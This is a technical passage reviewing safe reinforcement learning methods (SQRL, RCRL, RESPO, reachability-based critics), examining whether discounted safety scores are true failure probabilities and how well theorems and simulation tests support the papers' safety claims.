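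A critic that accounts for the whole future avoids this conversion if it evaluates exactly the policy the robot will follow, because its score at the first step then covers the rest of the episode. In SQRL's fine-tuning procedure, however, the critic stays fixed while the policy changes, so each check covers one new action followed by the old policy. Suppose that every new action carries an immediate 5% risk and that the old policy would be perfectly safe afterwards. An exact, undiscounted critic would output 5% at each step, below the 10% threshold, yet 79% of 30-step episodes would fail.

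### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues also offer a proof that every policy produced during fine-tuning keeps its discounted score below ε. They make four assumptions, which they say hold for the analysis "but not in our experiments":

1. The critic's output is exact for every state and action that the system has experienced.
2. Any transition into a failure state has a probability of either zero or more than ε.
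3. The pre-training data cover all states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state.

The theorem's conclusion is about the discounted score, and the lemma behind it uses the term "discounted probability". Even if all four assumptions held, the theorem would not give a limit on the actual probability of failure.

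The second assumption rules out small risks. With ε = 0.1, no action may have a 5% chance of causing a fall at the next step. The assumption is meant to ensure that the filter catches every directly dangerous action, but the discount again lets some through. An action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption but scores only 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, so the filter allows it. The proof would need a minimum risk of ε/γ, or about 14%.

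The fourth assumption is too weak for its purpose. A state in which every action has a 99% probability of failure satisfies it, but the filter would reject every action there. The critic learned only from the pre-training task, yet none of the assumptions requires the harder task to have the same dynamics. In one of their tests, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25% between the two phases.

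The paper's discussion section describes the result as "guarantees of safety under standard assumptions". Exact critics and full data coverage are common assumptions in such proofs, but the theorem also rules out small risks, which is not a standard assumption. The theorem lists its conditions explicitly. However, describing the score as a true probability is wrong for any γ below 1, even under all the listed assumptions.

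### How often the robots failed

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier safe-learning methods on three simulated tasks. They plot cumulative failures as curves and give no totals, so the figures below are the rates reported in their text.

In the navigation task, a point moved towards a goal past two lava pits while noise disturbed its actions. With SQRL, the point fell into a pit in 1% of cases during fine-tuning. In the second task, a four-legged robot pre-trained to run at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with the unfiltered method. If the 5% refers to episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times with SQRL, because fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps and no episode was longer than 500. In the third task, a robotic hand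 rotated a cube. It dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but performed the task better with the unfiltered method.

These results support the paper's main practical claim, that the critic makes learning safer. They do not show that the score is calibrated, that is, that actions scored 0.1 lead to failure 10% of the time. The failure rates of 1% and 5% happen to be below the threshold of 0.1, but that threshold would also have allowed policies that fail in most episodes.

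In theory, the critic evaluates the filtered policy, but Srinivasan and colleagues computed its training targets with actions from the unfiltered policy, because a critic that started out too pessimistic would otherwise have rejected most safe actions. If the filter lowers the risk, this choice raises the score, counteracting the discount. Nobody measured the size of this effect, so the score is even harder to interpret.

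### Overestimating the risk on purpose

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) added a term to a failure-indicator critic's training objective to make its risk estimates conservative. The term raises the critic's output for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data. With enough weight on this term, the critic overestimates the risk of the current policy's actions.

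They also chose a better target. Their constraint limits the undiscounted sum of failure signals over an episode. Since an episode ends at its first failure, that sum is 0 or 1 and its average is the probability that an episode fails. They convert the permitted probability χ into a threshold for single actions,

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the previous round of training).

If χ = 0.03, as in their experiments, and γ = 0.99, chosen here for illustration, the threshold after a round without failures is 0.0003. SQRL's threshold was 0.1 throughout. If the recent failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold becomes negative, and the software falls back on the action with the lowest score.

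Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that, without a known model of the system, they "can at best reduce" the probability of failure in each episode. Their abstract is bolder and says that the method will "provably upper bound the likelihood of catastrophic failures" throughout training. The theorem behind it gives the following limit for an updated policy, which holds with high probability:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

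Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of an action. The number δ limits how much one update may change the policy, and ε_C is the largest average extra risk in any state. The only guarantee available in advance is that ε_C is at most 2. With that value, and with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, again for illustration, the last term is about 2,800. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, Δ is at most 2, so the Δ term subtracts at most 200. The limit is therefore far above 1 and does not constrain a probability at these settings. It becomes informative only if the updates are very small or ε_C is far below 2.

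The constraint is on the undiscounted probability of failure, but the proof relies on inequalities from earlier work that apply to discounted totals. The proof therefore bounds the discounted score, which can be well below the probability of failure.

In five simulated tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods for safe exploration. They also report "quite a few failures" with χ set to 0, which they attribute mainly to the neural network's errors early in training. They say that zero failures is impossible when the critic can learn about danger only from failures. Their results fit their cautious sentence better than they fit their abstract.

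### How to obtain a probability or a bound on one

The most direct remedy is to drop the discount and fix a horizon. Let P_h(s, a) be the probability of failure within the next h steps. Then P₀ = 0, and for a state that has not failed,

P_h(s, a) = E[ I(s′) + (1 − I(s′)) P_{h−1}(s′, a′) ].

Each value depends only on values for shorter horizons, so the calculation ends after h rounds and needs no discount to converge. Over an infinite horizon, the undiscounted equation can have several solutions, as can the undiscounted equation for margins.

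*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a recursion of this form. Its critic estimates the probability that an action, followed by a backup policy trained only for safety, leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. For systems with a manageable number of states and actions, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a table of values converges to this probability. They assume that the horizon is long enough to reveal every action whose long-run risk exceeds the permitted level.

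Goodall and Belardinelli also treat the risk per step as a budget. Each step t has a limit εₜ, and the limits add up to at most ε, the permitted risk per episode. A simple choice is to divide ε by the number of steps. They state that the risk over the whole episode then stays within ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. As stated, this doesn't account for the backup policy's risk and the step budgets adding up. Suppose that ε is 10% and an episode has two steps with a budget of 5% each. At the first step no other action is safer, so the backup policy takes over, and it fails with a probability of 9%. At the second step the backup policy would be safe, but the filter accepts another action with a risk of 4.9%. The total risk is about 13.5%. The argument works if the backup policy's initial risk plus all the step budgets is below ε.

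In tests with known transition probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli's method met the required safety probability in three of four tasks. In the fourth, it reached 0.951 ± 0.009 against a requirement of 0.96, which they count as satisfied within empirical error. They note that equal budgets are usually too cautious, and that treating the step limits as freely tunable settings loses the guarantee. SQRL's single threshold, which Srinivasan and colleagues tuned for each environment, is such a setting.

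An engineer can sometimes convert a discounted critic's output into an upper bound on the probability of failure. If an episode lasts at most T steps, every failure counts for at least γᵀ, so the probability of failure is at most Q/γᵀ. For γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the bound is 2.7 times the score, which may still be useful, but for SQRL's navigation task it is about 410,000 times the score.

Pan and colleagues discount success instead of failure in their lower bound on the probability of success. They start from an equation in which the value is 1 in the target, 0 in the failure set and γE[v(s′)] elsewhere. Subtracting this value from 1 gives an upper limit on the probability of failing before arrival. If a robot is certain to arrive safely in 20 steps and γ is 0.9, the value is 0.12. The limit on failure is then 88%, which is true but of little use. In SQRL, which discounts failure, a value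 of 0.12 can mean certain failure.

This equation gives a learner no feedback until it reaches the target, so Pan and colleagues replaced it with the version that uses fixed margins in the target and failure sets. With equal training in four simulated tasks, success rates were 32% to 47% with the simple equation and 78% to 94% with their version.

Pan and colleagues divide the value by a correction factor φ, a second learned quantity. It is the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the target. For the simple equation, this division would recover the exact probability of success, because the exact value is that probability multiplied by φ. For their own equation, the relation is only approximate. The quotient will also overstate the chance of success if the network underestimates φ. They use the quotient to guide training and state that it is "not a certified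 probability bound". The undivided value is a bound, provided that it solves the equation exactly.

### When a discounted score still ranks actions correctly

SQRL's filter may not need probabilities if it scores dangerous actions higher than safe ones and its threshold is tuned by trial and error. Srinivasan and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In their navigation task, changing the threshold changed how much risk the system took. The point went the long way around the lava pits at a threshold of 0.05 and straight between them at 0.2. They do not report how often it fell at either threshold, so we can't tell whether 0.2 corresponds to a 20% risk. The threshold also affects how far ahead the filter detects an inevitable failure. At γ = 0.65, this is up to six steps with the lower threshold and up to three with the higher one.

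The reply is correct when dangerous actions lead to failure quickly. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove a result of this type for deterministic systems. They add a penalty −C to the reward at every step after a failure and assume that any state from which failure is unavoidable leads to it within H steps. If

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

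where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards, the optimal discounted value of every safe action exceeds that of every unsafe one. For rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, the penalty must exceed 0.11 when γ is 0.99, but 34 when γ is 0.7. The proof needs only the order of the values, and it holds even though none of them is a probability.

Thomas and colleagues extend the argument to an uncertain model by assuming the worst next state among those possible under the model. Because this assumption made the system too cautious to explore, their practical algorithm averages over several models instead, which the proof does not cover.

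A pure failure score works under similar conditions. In a deterministic system with γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, the filter rejects every action that makes failure unavoidable if the failure always follows within six steps. The filter also has to accept actions after which failure is still avoidable, which requires the critic to evaluate a policy that avoids it.

When outcomes are random, the score can rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose one action leads to certain failure in ten steps, and another has a 5% chance of failure at the next step and is safe otherwise. At γ = 0.7 the first scores 0.028 and the second 0.035, so the filter selects the action that is certain to fail. The ranking is reliable if failures come after similar delays whichever action the system takes. If every possible failure lies between 1 and H steps ahead, an action is certainly riskier than another when its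 score is more than (1/γ)ᴴ⁻¹ times as high. For H = 6, that factor is about 6 at γ = 0.7 and 1.05 at γ = 0.99.

Applying the filter again at every step helps only if a warning arrives while the system can still recover. A car that needs five steps to brake can rely on a score that becomes large six steps before a collision. Goodall and Belardinelli mention a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. If the ascent takes a hundred steps, the same score stays near zero until long after the submarine must start to surface.

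## Feasible-set claims proved without randomness and tested with it

A safety filter corrects a policy's actions one at a time. Other methods make safety a constraint during training, so that one policy learns both to do its task and to avoid violations. Papers on these methods make claims about the feasible set, which is the set of states from which a system can avoid violations forever. In a deterministic system, every state is either in this set or outside it. When outcomes are random, a state has only a probability of leading to a violation, so theorems about the deterministic set no longer apply.

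Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove their main theorem for deterministic systems. They state this condition in the paper's body but not its abstract. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this restriction and instead train a network to predict the probability of a violation. Their equation for that probability is correct, but the network learns a discounted version of it. Their safety condition also requires a cost of exactly zero, which a network can only approximate.

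### The largest feasible set and its theorem

Yu and colleagues define the feasible set of a policy as the states from which that policy never violates a constraint. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can avoid violations forever. Their first test system is a double integrator, a point on a line whose controller sets its acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. Position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. At a velocity of 2, the point needs a distance of 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 to stop. It can just stop in time from position 1, but not from position 2, so the latter state lies outside the largest feasible set even though it violates no constraint yet.

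RCRL trains a margin critic for the current policy. The paper describes the critic's value as "the worst constraint violation in the long term", meaning the worst moment on a single trajectory. The value does not account for the worst disturbance, because the paper's model has no disturbances. Each action leads to one definite next state, which the paper calls "a reasonable assumption in safe control problems".

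For starting states inside the largest feasible set, the policy should collect as much reward as possible without ever violating the constraint. For the others, it should keep the worst violation small. The abstract claims that training converges to a local optimum where "the largest feasible set can be guaranteed". Two results support this claim:

- If the starting states include the whole largest feasible set, any policy that satisfies the constraint has the largest feasible set as its own.
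- Training converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem.

The first result follows almost directly from the definitions, since the constraint requires safety from every state where safety is possible. The second assumes finitely many states and actions, smooth networks, and learning rates that shrink at different speeds for the critic, the policy and a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is a learned weight on safety that grows while the policy violates the constraint. For states outside the feasible set, the multiplier would grow without bound, so Yu and colleagues cap it. They prove that the capped problem matches the original as the cap tends to infinity. With a finite cap, training could converge to a policy that still violates the constraint in some feasible states.

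The discount factor γ leaves another gap, even in a finite deterministic system. The proof treats the critic's limit as the policy's true safety value, but it uses the discounted equation, which can miss a failure that is certain but many steps away. The listed settings for the quadrotor test include a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 360 steps, long enough for this to happen. The theorem therefore supports the claim about the largest feasible set only as γ tends to 1.

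### What RCRL learns when outcomes are random

Yu and colleagues write expectations over the next state in their equations, although their model makes these unnecessary. In the training target, the average comes after the comparison with the current margin. In the convergence proof it comes before:

- training target: (1 − γ) g(s) + γ E[ min{ g(s), V(s′) } ]
- proof: (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[V(s′)] }

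Both formulas are written here with positive margins for safe states. They agree when there is only one possible next state, but can differ widely when the next state is random. The second has the same form as Rao and colleagues' equation. Each formula has a unique solution, so the method would still converge with random next states, but the limit would no longer identify a feasible set.

The method also has two versions, which would learn different quantities when outcomes are random. The off-policy version trains on single stored transitions with the target above, and would learn the value of an ordinary margin critic. The on-policy version collects complete episodes with the current policy and fits the network to the worst violation in the rest of each episode, so it would learn the expected minimum margin over the episode.

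The policies were random during training, with Gaussian noise added to their actions for exploration. The evaluation used the mean action without noise, so the tested policies were deterministic, as the theorem assumes. But the on-policy critic's targets came from episodes run with the noisy policy.

The double integrator is deterministic, and Yu and colleagues describe no noise in the motion of their simulated quadrotor. Their third group of tests used Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move among obstacles. In these tests, the networks received only sensor readings, such as distances from a simulated lidar. Two situations can produce the same reading and then develop differently, so the critic may be unable to predict the next reading even if the physics is deterministic. An appendix lists differences between the theory and the experiments, including continuous states, neural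 networks and exploration noise, but does not mention incomplete observation.

### How much testing lies behind the zero-violation result

Yu and colleagues compared the learned set with a numerical solution for the double integrator and found a close match. This is their best evidence for the claim about feasible sets, because the test satisfies the theorem's assumption about the dynamics and has a known answer.

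In the quadrotor task, the quadrotor was rewarded for following a circle of radius 1 centred at a height of 1, while the constraint required its height to stay between 0.5 and 1.5. Accurate tracking would therefore break the constraint. Yu and colleagues report a "zero-violation policy", averaged over five independent training runs. Each evaluation consisted of four flights, starting at rest from fixed positions. If they evaluated all five runs this way, the reported zero at any point in training is based on 20 flights.

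Yu and colleagues chose the four positions because the quadrotor could stay safe in each by hovering. The states that are difficult to classify as feasible or infeasible are those where the quadrotor is already moving towards a boundary. Yu and colleagues plot the critic's values for such states but do not report flights from them. The count of zero violations therefore supports the claim that the policy can fly its task from rest without a violation, but it does not test whether the critic's boundary for the feasible set is correct.

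In Safety Gym, they report that their method satisfied the constraint better than the others they tried. They show violation rates as training curves, without giving the number of training runs or evaluation episodes. Finite episodes cannot establish their conclusion that the method "generates persistently safe agents" after training. They add that the method causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set.

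### A probability in place of a margin

Ganai, Gong and colleagues describe RCRL as "limited to learning deterministic policies in deterministic environments". They also object that outside the feasible set it reduces only the largest violation, so it may leave a system committing smaller violations indefinitely even when the system could recover.

To illustrate this, they trained both methods on the double integrator and started them outside the feasible set. Their method, RESPO, returned to the feasible set, but RCRL did not. However, they set the cost to 1 for every violation and 0 otherwise, so the worst future violation was the same in all infeasible states and gave RCRL almost no information about which way to go. The objection is valid for such costs, but Yu and colleagues used a graded margin in their own double-integrator test, which would give more guidance.

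RESPO uses a quantity that remains meaningful in random systems. Let I(s) be 1 in a state of violation and 0 elsewhere, and let φ(s) be the probability that a trajectory from s ever includes a violation. Ganai and colleagues prove that

φ(s) = max{ I(s), E[φ(s′)] }.

The proof has to move the average inside the maximum, which is allowed because I(s) is always 0 or 1. If I(s) is 1, every trajectory from s includes a violation, and both sides equal 1. If I(s) is 0, taking the maximum of 0 and a probability leaves the probability unchanged. A margin has intermediate values that cap some outcomes and leave others unchanged, so averaging first gives a different answer. In the drone example, φ is 1 at the wall and 0 in open air, so the yard and the corridor both get 0.5, the true probability of a crash.

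The network in RESPO does not learn this equation. To make training converge, Ganai and colleagues add a discount and use the target

max{ I(s), γ p(s′) }.

They introduce p as a function that captures the probability of violation. Its exact solution equals SQRL's discounted failure score, except in the failure state itself. In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues note that the discounted safety Bellman equation reduces to the same update when a 0-or-1 signal replaces the margin. With their discount factor of 0.99, a violation certain to happen in 300 steps gives a score of 0.05.

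The discount does not affect the set where the score is exactly zero. If a violation has positive probability at some finite time, the score is positive, however small it may be. An exact network would therefore identify the feasible set correctly, although its other outputs would not be probabilities. A trained network has the same precision problem as it would with El-Hajj and colleagues' equation.

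RESPO also needs p to be the probability of a violation under the safest policy, but its training data come from the current policy. Ganai and colleagues address this by having p learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. Their convergence proof shows that p approaches the safest policy's feasible set as the multiplier tends to infinity. When they made p learn ten times faster or slower, reward fell by about half and violations generally stayed the same. Changing the rate by a further factor of ten brought reward close to zero.

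### From zero cost to persistent safety

RESPO does not use p to decide directly whether an action is safe. It uses p to weight two training goals, namely gaining reward under a safety constraint and reducing violations. The constraint applies to the expected discounted cost,

V_c(s) = E[ h(s₀) + γ h(s₁) + γ² h(s₂) + … ],

where the cost h is zero in safe states and positive in others. Ganai and colleagues prove that V_c(s) is zero if and only if the policy is persistently safe from s. The costs cannot be negative, so they cannot cancel one another, and the sum has mean zero only if violations have probability zero. Unlike a margin critic at zero, an exact cost of zero supports a worst-case reading for every outcome that the random model allows, apart from events of probability zero.

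The proposition applies only to an exact zero. Suppose the true value is 0.01, each violation costs at least 1, and γ is 0.99. This could mean a 1% chance of a violation now and safety afterwards, or a violation that is certain to happen about 458 steps ahead. As with SQRL's score, dividing by γᵀ gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation within T steps. If every violation costs at least H, the bound is

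V_c / (γᵀ H).

If the expected discounted cost V_c is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99, and every violation has a cost of at least H = 1, the probability of a violation within 100 steps is at most 2.7%. If a violation can have a cost as low as 0.1, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit, the bound rises to 27%. Applying the bound to a trained critic also requires knowing how far the network's output may fall below the true V_c. RESPO's cost critic has a linear output layer, so its estimate can be negative, although the true value cannot.

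For random systems, Ganai and colleagues write the constraint as V_c(s) = 0 "with probability" 1 − φ*(s), where φ* belongs to the safest policy. But V_c(s) is an average over trajectories, so it is a fixed number for a given policy and state. Wherever φ*(s) is above zero, V_c(s) is positive for every policy, and the equation cannot hold. They probably mean that the total cost of a single trajectory should be zero with that probability. Their training procedure adds the expected cost to the objective with a learned weight, which enforces neither version exactly.

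They work out how large this weight must be for safety always to take priority over reward. It suffices that the weight exceeds

R / ((1 − γ) γᵀ Δ P),

where R is the largest reward, Δ the smallest difference between two costs, and P the smallest positive probability of reaching a state in the sampled trajectories. With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, and R and Δ both equal to 1, this is about 2.3 million divided by P. In a comparison with a standard method that also demanded zero cost, they found that the weight quickly grew too large and the policy earned almost no reward. The theory thus calls for a weight that would be hard to use in practice.

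### RESPO's results in random environments

Ganai and colleagues say they tested RESPO in settings where "the environment and/or policy are stochastic". They describe added noise in the transitions for only one of the six main benchmarks, a simulated drone called DroneCircle. They trained each method with five random seeds and 9 million simulated steps. They report violations as training curves, without a number of evaluation episodes, and summarise RESPO's results in words:

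| Task | What counts as a violation | RESPO's violations |
|---|---|---|
| DroneCircle | Leaving a zone between two boundaries, with 5% Gaussian noise at every step | Almost 0 |
| BallRun | Exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary | Almost 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Running too far backwards | 0 |
| Reacher | Moving a robotic arm into an unsafe region | Second lowest of the methods tested |
| CarGoal | Touching fragile objects or entering hazards | Within an "acceptable range" |
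| PointButton | Hitting moving objects, hazards or wrong buttons | Among the lowest of the safe methods |

The zero comes from a task whose description includes no transition noise. In DroneCircle, the feasible set may be empty. An ordinary Gaussian distribution is unbounded, so at every step there is some chance, however small, that noise will push the drone across a boundary. φ is then positive everywhere, and the claim of "persistent safety" in the feasible set applies to no states. A useful claim for this task would give the probability of leaving the zone during one episode. Training curves of average cost do not provide this probability, since a few long violations and many short ones can have the same average.

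The comparison with RCRL does not isolate the effect of randomness either. RCRL had more than three times as many violations as RESPO in PointButton. It also had very many in HalfCheetah, where the paper describes no noise in the dynamics. Ganai and colleagues also tried adding their violation-probability network to RCRL, but its costs remained high. They attribute the high costs to the weak training signal from the worst violation and to RCRL's failure to return to the feasible set. The experiments therefore support RESPO as a training method more strongly than its account of persistent safety.

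### The survey's table and its wording on guarantees

Ganai, Gao and Herbert, the three authors of the 2024 survey, all worked on RESPO as well. A table in the survey lists 14 works by the type of disturbance they consider. Grouping its rows by whether the method needs a model of the system gives the following counts:

| Access to a model | Disturbance considered | Works | Largest state tested |
|---|---|---|---|
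| Needs a model | Adversarial, in one case also random | 6 | 2 to 10 variables |
| Needs a model | Random in learning, none in reachability analysis | 1 | 6 variables |
| No model | None | 5 | 6 to 112 variables |
| No model | Random dynamics | 1 | 76 variables |
| No model | Unseen or random environments | 1 | Camera images |

The five model-free methods without disturbances include those of Fisac et al., Hsu et al., and Yu et al. RESPO is the model-free method for random dynamics. No model-free method in the table handles adversarial disturbances, as a worst-case reading would require. The methods that do handle them were tested on systems with at most ten state variables.

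The survey's abstract says that recent methods learn high-performing policies "while maintaining safety guarantees", and its introduction says that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can guarantee safety "under all possible disturbances". The second claim is correct for the classical theory, but a reader could easily assume that it also holds for the learned methods. For the five model-free methods without disturbances, the strongest available guarantee applies to an exact solution for a deterministic system.

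Ganai and colleagues give readers enough information to avoid this mistake. They say that most of the works they cover either have no disturbance variable or treat disturbances as random samples. They present RCRL under a heading for deterministic systems, and they say it is still an open challenge to verify that learned approximations do not compromise the guarantees. The mistake arises when someone repeats the sentence from the abstract without the table.

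### Deterministic and worst-case claims in 2026

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from a worst-case definition in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*. Their car must avoid a sudden obstacle on a slippery road without spinning. Their margin combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability. They replace the usual minimum of the two with a smooth approximation that is always slightly lower, and therefore more cautious.

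They define the safe set as the states from which one control signal keeps the car safe over a fixed horizon, whatever the disturbance does. They also describe it as the complement of the states from which some disturbance defeats every control signal, which is a different definition. For example, a gust might push the car to either side of a narrow lane. Steering against the gust would keep the car safe in either case, but no single steering signal works for both. The state therefore fails the first definition and passes the second. A driver who reacts to the gust as it develops has more information than the first definition allows and less than the second. Akametalu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by specifying what each side knows when it acts.

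Jiang and colleagues describe the states outside the safe set as "guaranteed to violate the safety constraints". Under their definition, a state is outside the safe set if some disturbance would cause a violation from there, but that disturbance may never occur.

The method approximates the safe set with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data, here from a real car in extreme manoeuvres. The recordings contain only the disturbances that occurred, so a guarantee against every disturbance in a set would need further assumptions about the rest. The method then converts the learned value into a safety cost and trains a driving policy within a constrained Markov decision process. This framework usually limits an expected total cost, which weights a severe outcome by its probability, so training would replace a worst-case definition of safety with an average.

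Their abstract claims less than the definition might suggest. It reports that, in simulation and on a real vehicle, the car reached its goal more often, manoeuvred more smoothly and kept larger margins than with the comparison methods. None of these claims depends on having found the worst-case safe set.

Rao and colleagues' unified Bellman operator includes an explicit adversary but averages over random transitions inside the equation. If the adversary minimizes that average, it can pass over a dangerous option. Suppose the current margin is 1 and the adversary can choose between two gusts. The first always leads to a value of 0.5. The second leads to 3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The adversary chooses the first gust, so the state gets a positive value for any γ, even though the second gust causes a crash half the time. The resulting value is neither a worst-case margin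 nor a probability of safety, because the equation takes the worst case over the adversary's choices but averages over the remaining randomness.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) states more directly that its analysis assumes deterministic dynamics and does not bound the critic's error. To apply its safety argument to a robot in gusty wind, an engineer would need to extend the argument to random transitions and bound the trained critic's error.

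## A 99% success threshold and the success rates measured in simulation

In a random system, the useful safety claim is usually a probability, such as a 99% chance that a robot finishes its task without falling. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate this probability directly, without a discount factor, and uses it in a safety filter for a simulated one-legged robot. The filter replaces the robot's usual policy whenever the estimated probability of success drops below 99%. At the noise level used in training, the filtered robot succeeded in 97.2% of trials. A filter can check every step correctly and still succeed in fewer than 99% of runs, so the shortfall does not necessarily mean that the network was wrong.

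### Learning the probability of success

The method evaluates one fixed policy. V(s) stands for the probability that the system, starting from s, reaches a target set before it enters the failure set. Each simulated transition from s to s′ gives a training target for V(s):

- 0 if s is a failure state;
- 1 if s is in the target set;
- V(s′) otherwise.

The network's output settles at the average of these targets. Averaging causes no error here, because the update contains no minimum.

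Training needs only simulated transitions, so the engineer does not have to know the equations of motion or the distribution of the noise, which may be unbounded.

Pan and colleagues define a certificate for a fixed policy as a function that never exceeds the policy's true probability of success. Fontanari and colleagues' network only estimates this probability. Its output can be too high or too low, and it can even exceed 1 because the network's last layer is linear.

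### Runs that never end

Fontanari and colleagues assume that, with probability 1, every run eventually reaches the target or a failure. Without this assumption, the equation has more than one solution. For example, if a state leads only to itself, the update sets V there to its current value, so any number is a solution.

Their introductory example breaks the assumption as they state it. A point on a line moves according to

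x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w),

where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and the noise w between −4 and 4. The target is the interval from −2 to −1, and everything at or below −2 is a failure. Once x is above 5, the strongest possible pull towards the target subtracts 0.05 per step, while the factor 1.01 adds more than 0.05. The point moves away forever and never reaches either set. The equation allows any constant value for these runs, although the correct one is 0. States from which the point may escape inherit a share of the error. A rule that counts leaving some bounded range as a failure would fix this, but the problem statement has no such rule.

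In a second test, Fontanari and colleagues trained a network for the one-legged robot on failures alone, without a target. They describe this method as SQRL without its discount. The network rated every state unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe. They explain that the only fixed training label was 0, so all values drifted towards it. A simpler explanation may be that the test and the update used different time horizons. The test counted a state as safe if the robot stayed upright for 500 steps, but the update has no time limit. If noise eventually makes the robot fall from every state, its probability of never falling is 0 everywhere, and the network's ratings were correct for an unlimited horizon.

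### Labelling states with 4,000 runs each

To test the full method, Fontanari and colleagues needed to know the true probability of success in many states. They drew 1,000 states for each system by running the policy for a random number of steps from random starting points, and simulated 4,000 runs from each state. They labelled a state successful if they were confident that its probability of success was at least 0.99, and unsuccessful if they were confident that it was lower.

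For this they used the Wilson interval. The simplest interval for a probability takes the observed share of successes p̂ and adds a margin proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs. If all runs succeed, that margin is zero, as though the data had proved a probability of 1. The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the margin from each candidate probability p. It contains every p for which

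|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

The number z sets the confidence level and is about 2.81 for the 99.5% that Fontanari and colleagues chose. With p = 0.99 and n = 4,000, the right-hand side is 0.0044. A state therefore counts as successful if it has at most 22 failures, unsuccessful if it has at least 58, and unclear if it has 23 to 57.

Fontanari and colleagues left the unclear states, fewer than 4.5% of the total, out of the scoring. This is reasonable because nobody knows the right answer for them, but they are also the states closest to the threshold, where a network is most likely to be wrong. The test also checks only which side of 0.99 a state falls on, so it does not show that states with an output of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time.

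Even 4,000 successes in 4,000 runs would put the lower end of the interval at 99.8%. More runs would move it closer to 100%, but no finite number would raise it to 100%, because a failure may be too rare to have occurred yet. Fontanari and colleagues say this is why they test against 0.99 instead of 1.

### How much a clean record proves

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a test with no failures, setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability, at 95% confidence.

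| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 runs if one fails. The zero-violation result for RCRL's quadrotor is based on 20 flights at any point in training. The first row applies to this result only if those flights count as independent trials of one policy.

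Medical researchers use the same limit when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that zero observed events do not show that a treatment cannot cause the effect, and that reviewers should ask how many patients took part and for how long. Treating the limit as an estimate can overstate the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that regulators' use of the rule can assign an unobserved effect a higher frequency than it really has. Similarly, a robot with 100 clean runs may be safe far more than 97% of the time, but 100 runs are too few to show that.

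### A worst-case critic graded on a probability

Fontanari and colleagues used their labelled states to compare the new network with a worst-case critic. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) train that critic together with an opponent that picks the most harmful disturbance within a fixed bound. A positive value, if exact, means that some policy reaches the target safely whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues certify states separately rather than relying only on the sign of the trained critic's output.

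The comparison used two simulated systems. In the first, a drone overtook another on the way to a gate. In the second, the Hopper, a standard one-legged robot, had to reach the 50-metre mark without falling. On both systems, the new network had fewer missed alarms, meaning unsuccessful states that it approved, and fewer false alarms at the intended thresholds, judging by the median over repeated runs. For the Hopper, the worst-case critic's rate of missed alarms was about 4% higher than the new network's. The new network produced almost no false alarms.

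These two kinds of error do not count equally against the worst-case critic, because a false alarm in this test can be a correct worst-case answer. If a policy succeeds from a state 99.9% of the time but a perfectly timed series of gusts would defeat it, a worst-case critic should reject that state, and the test then records a false alarm. In the introductory example, the noise can be four times as strong as the control, so the worst case defeats every policy that starts outside the target, and the critic correctly rejects all those states. Li and colleagues had set the noise bound at 0.5 in that example, and Fontanari and colleagues raised it to 4. For the drones, the bound rose from 0.1 to 2 m/s². A larger bound makes a correct worst-case answer more pessimistic and so produces more false alarms in this test.

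If the critic approved a state and more than 1% of runs from it failed, that missed alarm means the critic's worst-case claim was false for the policy under test. All the simulated noise stayed within the bound, so every run from a state that is safe in the worst case would have succeeded. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that, for the Hopper, training did not find the worst disturbance. Their results are therefore evidence against a worst-case reading of this trained critic, but they provide little evidence about whether worst-case critics are too cautious.

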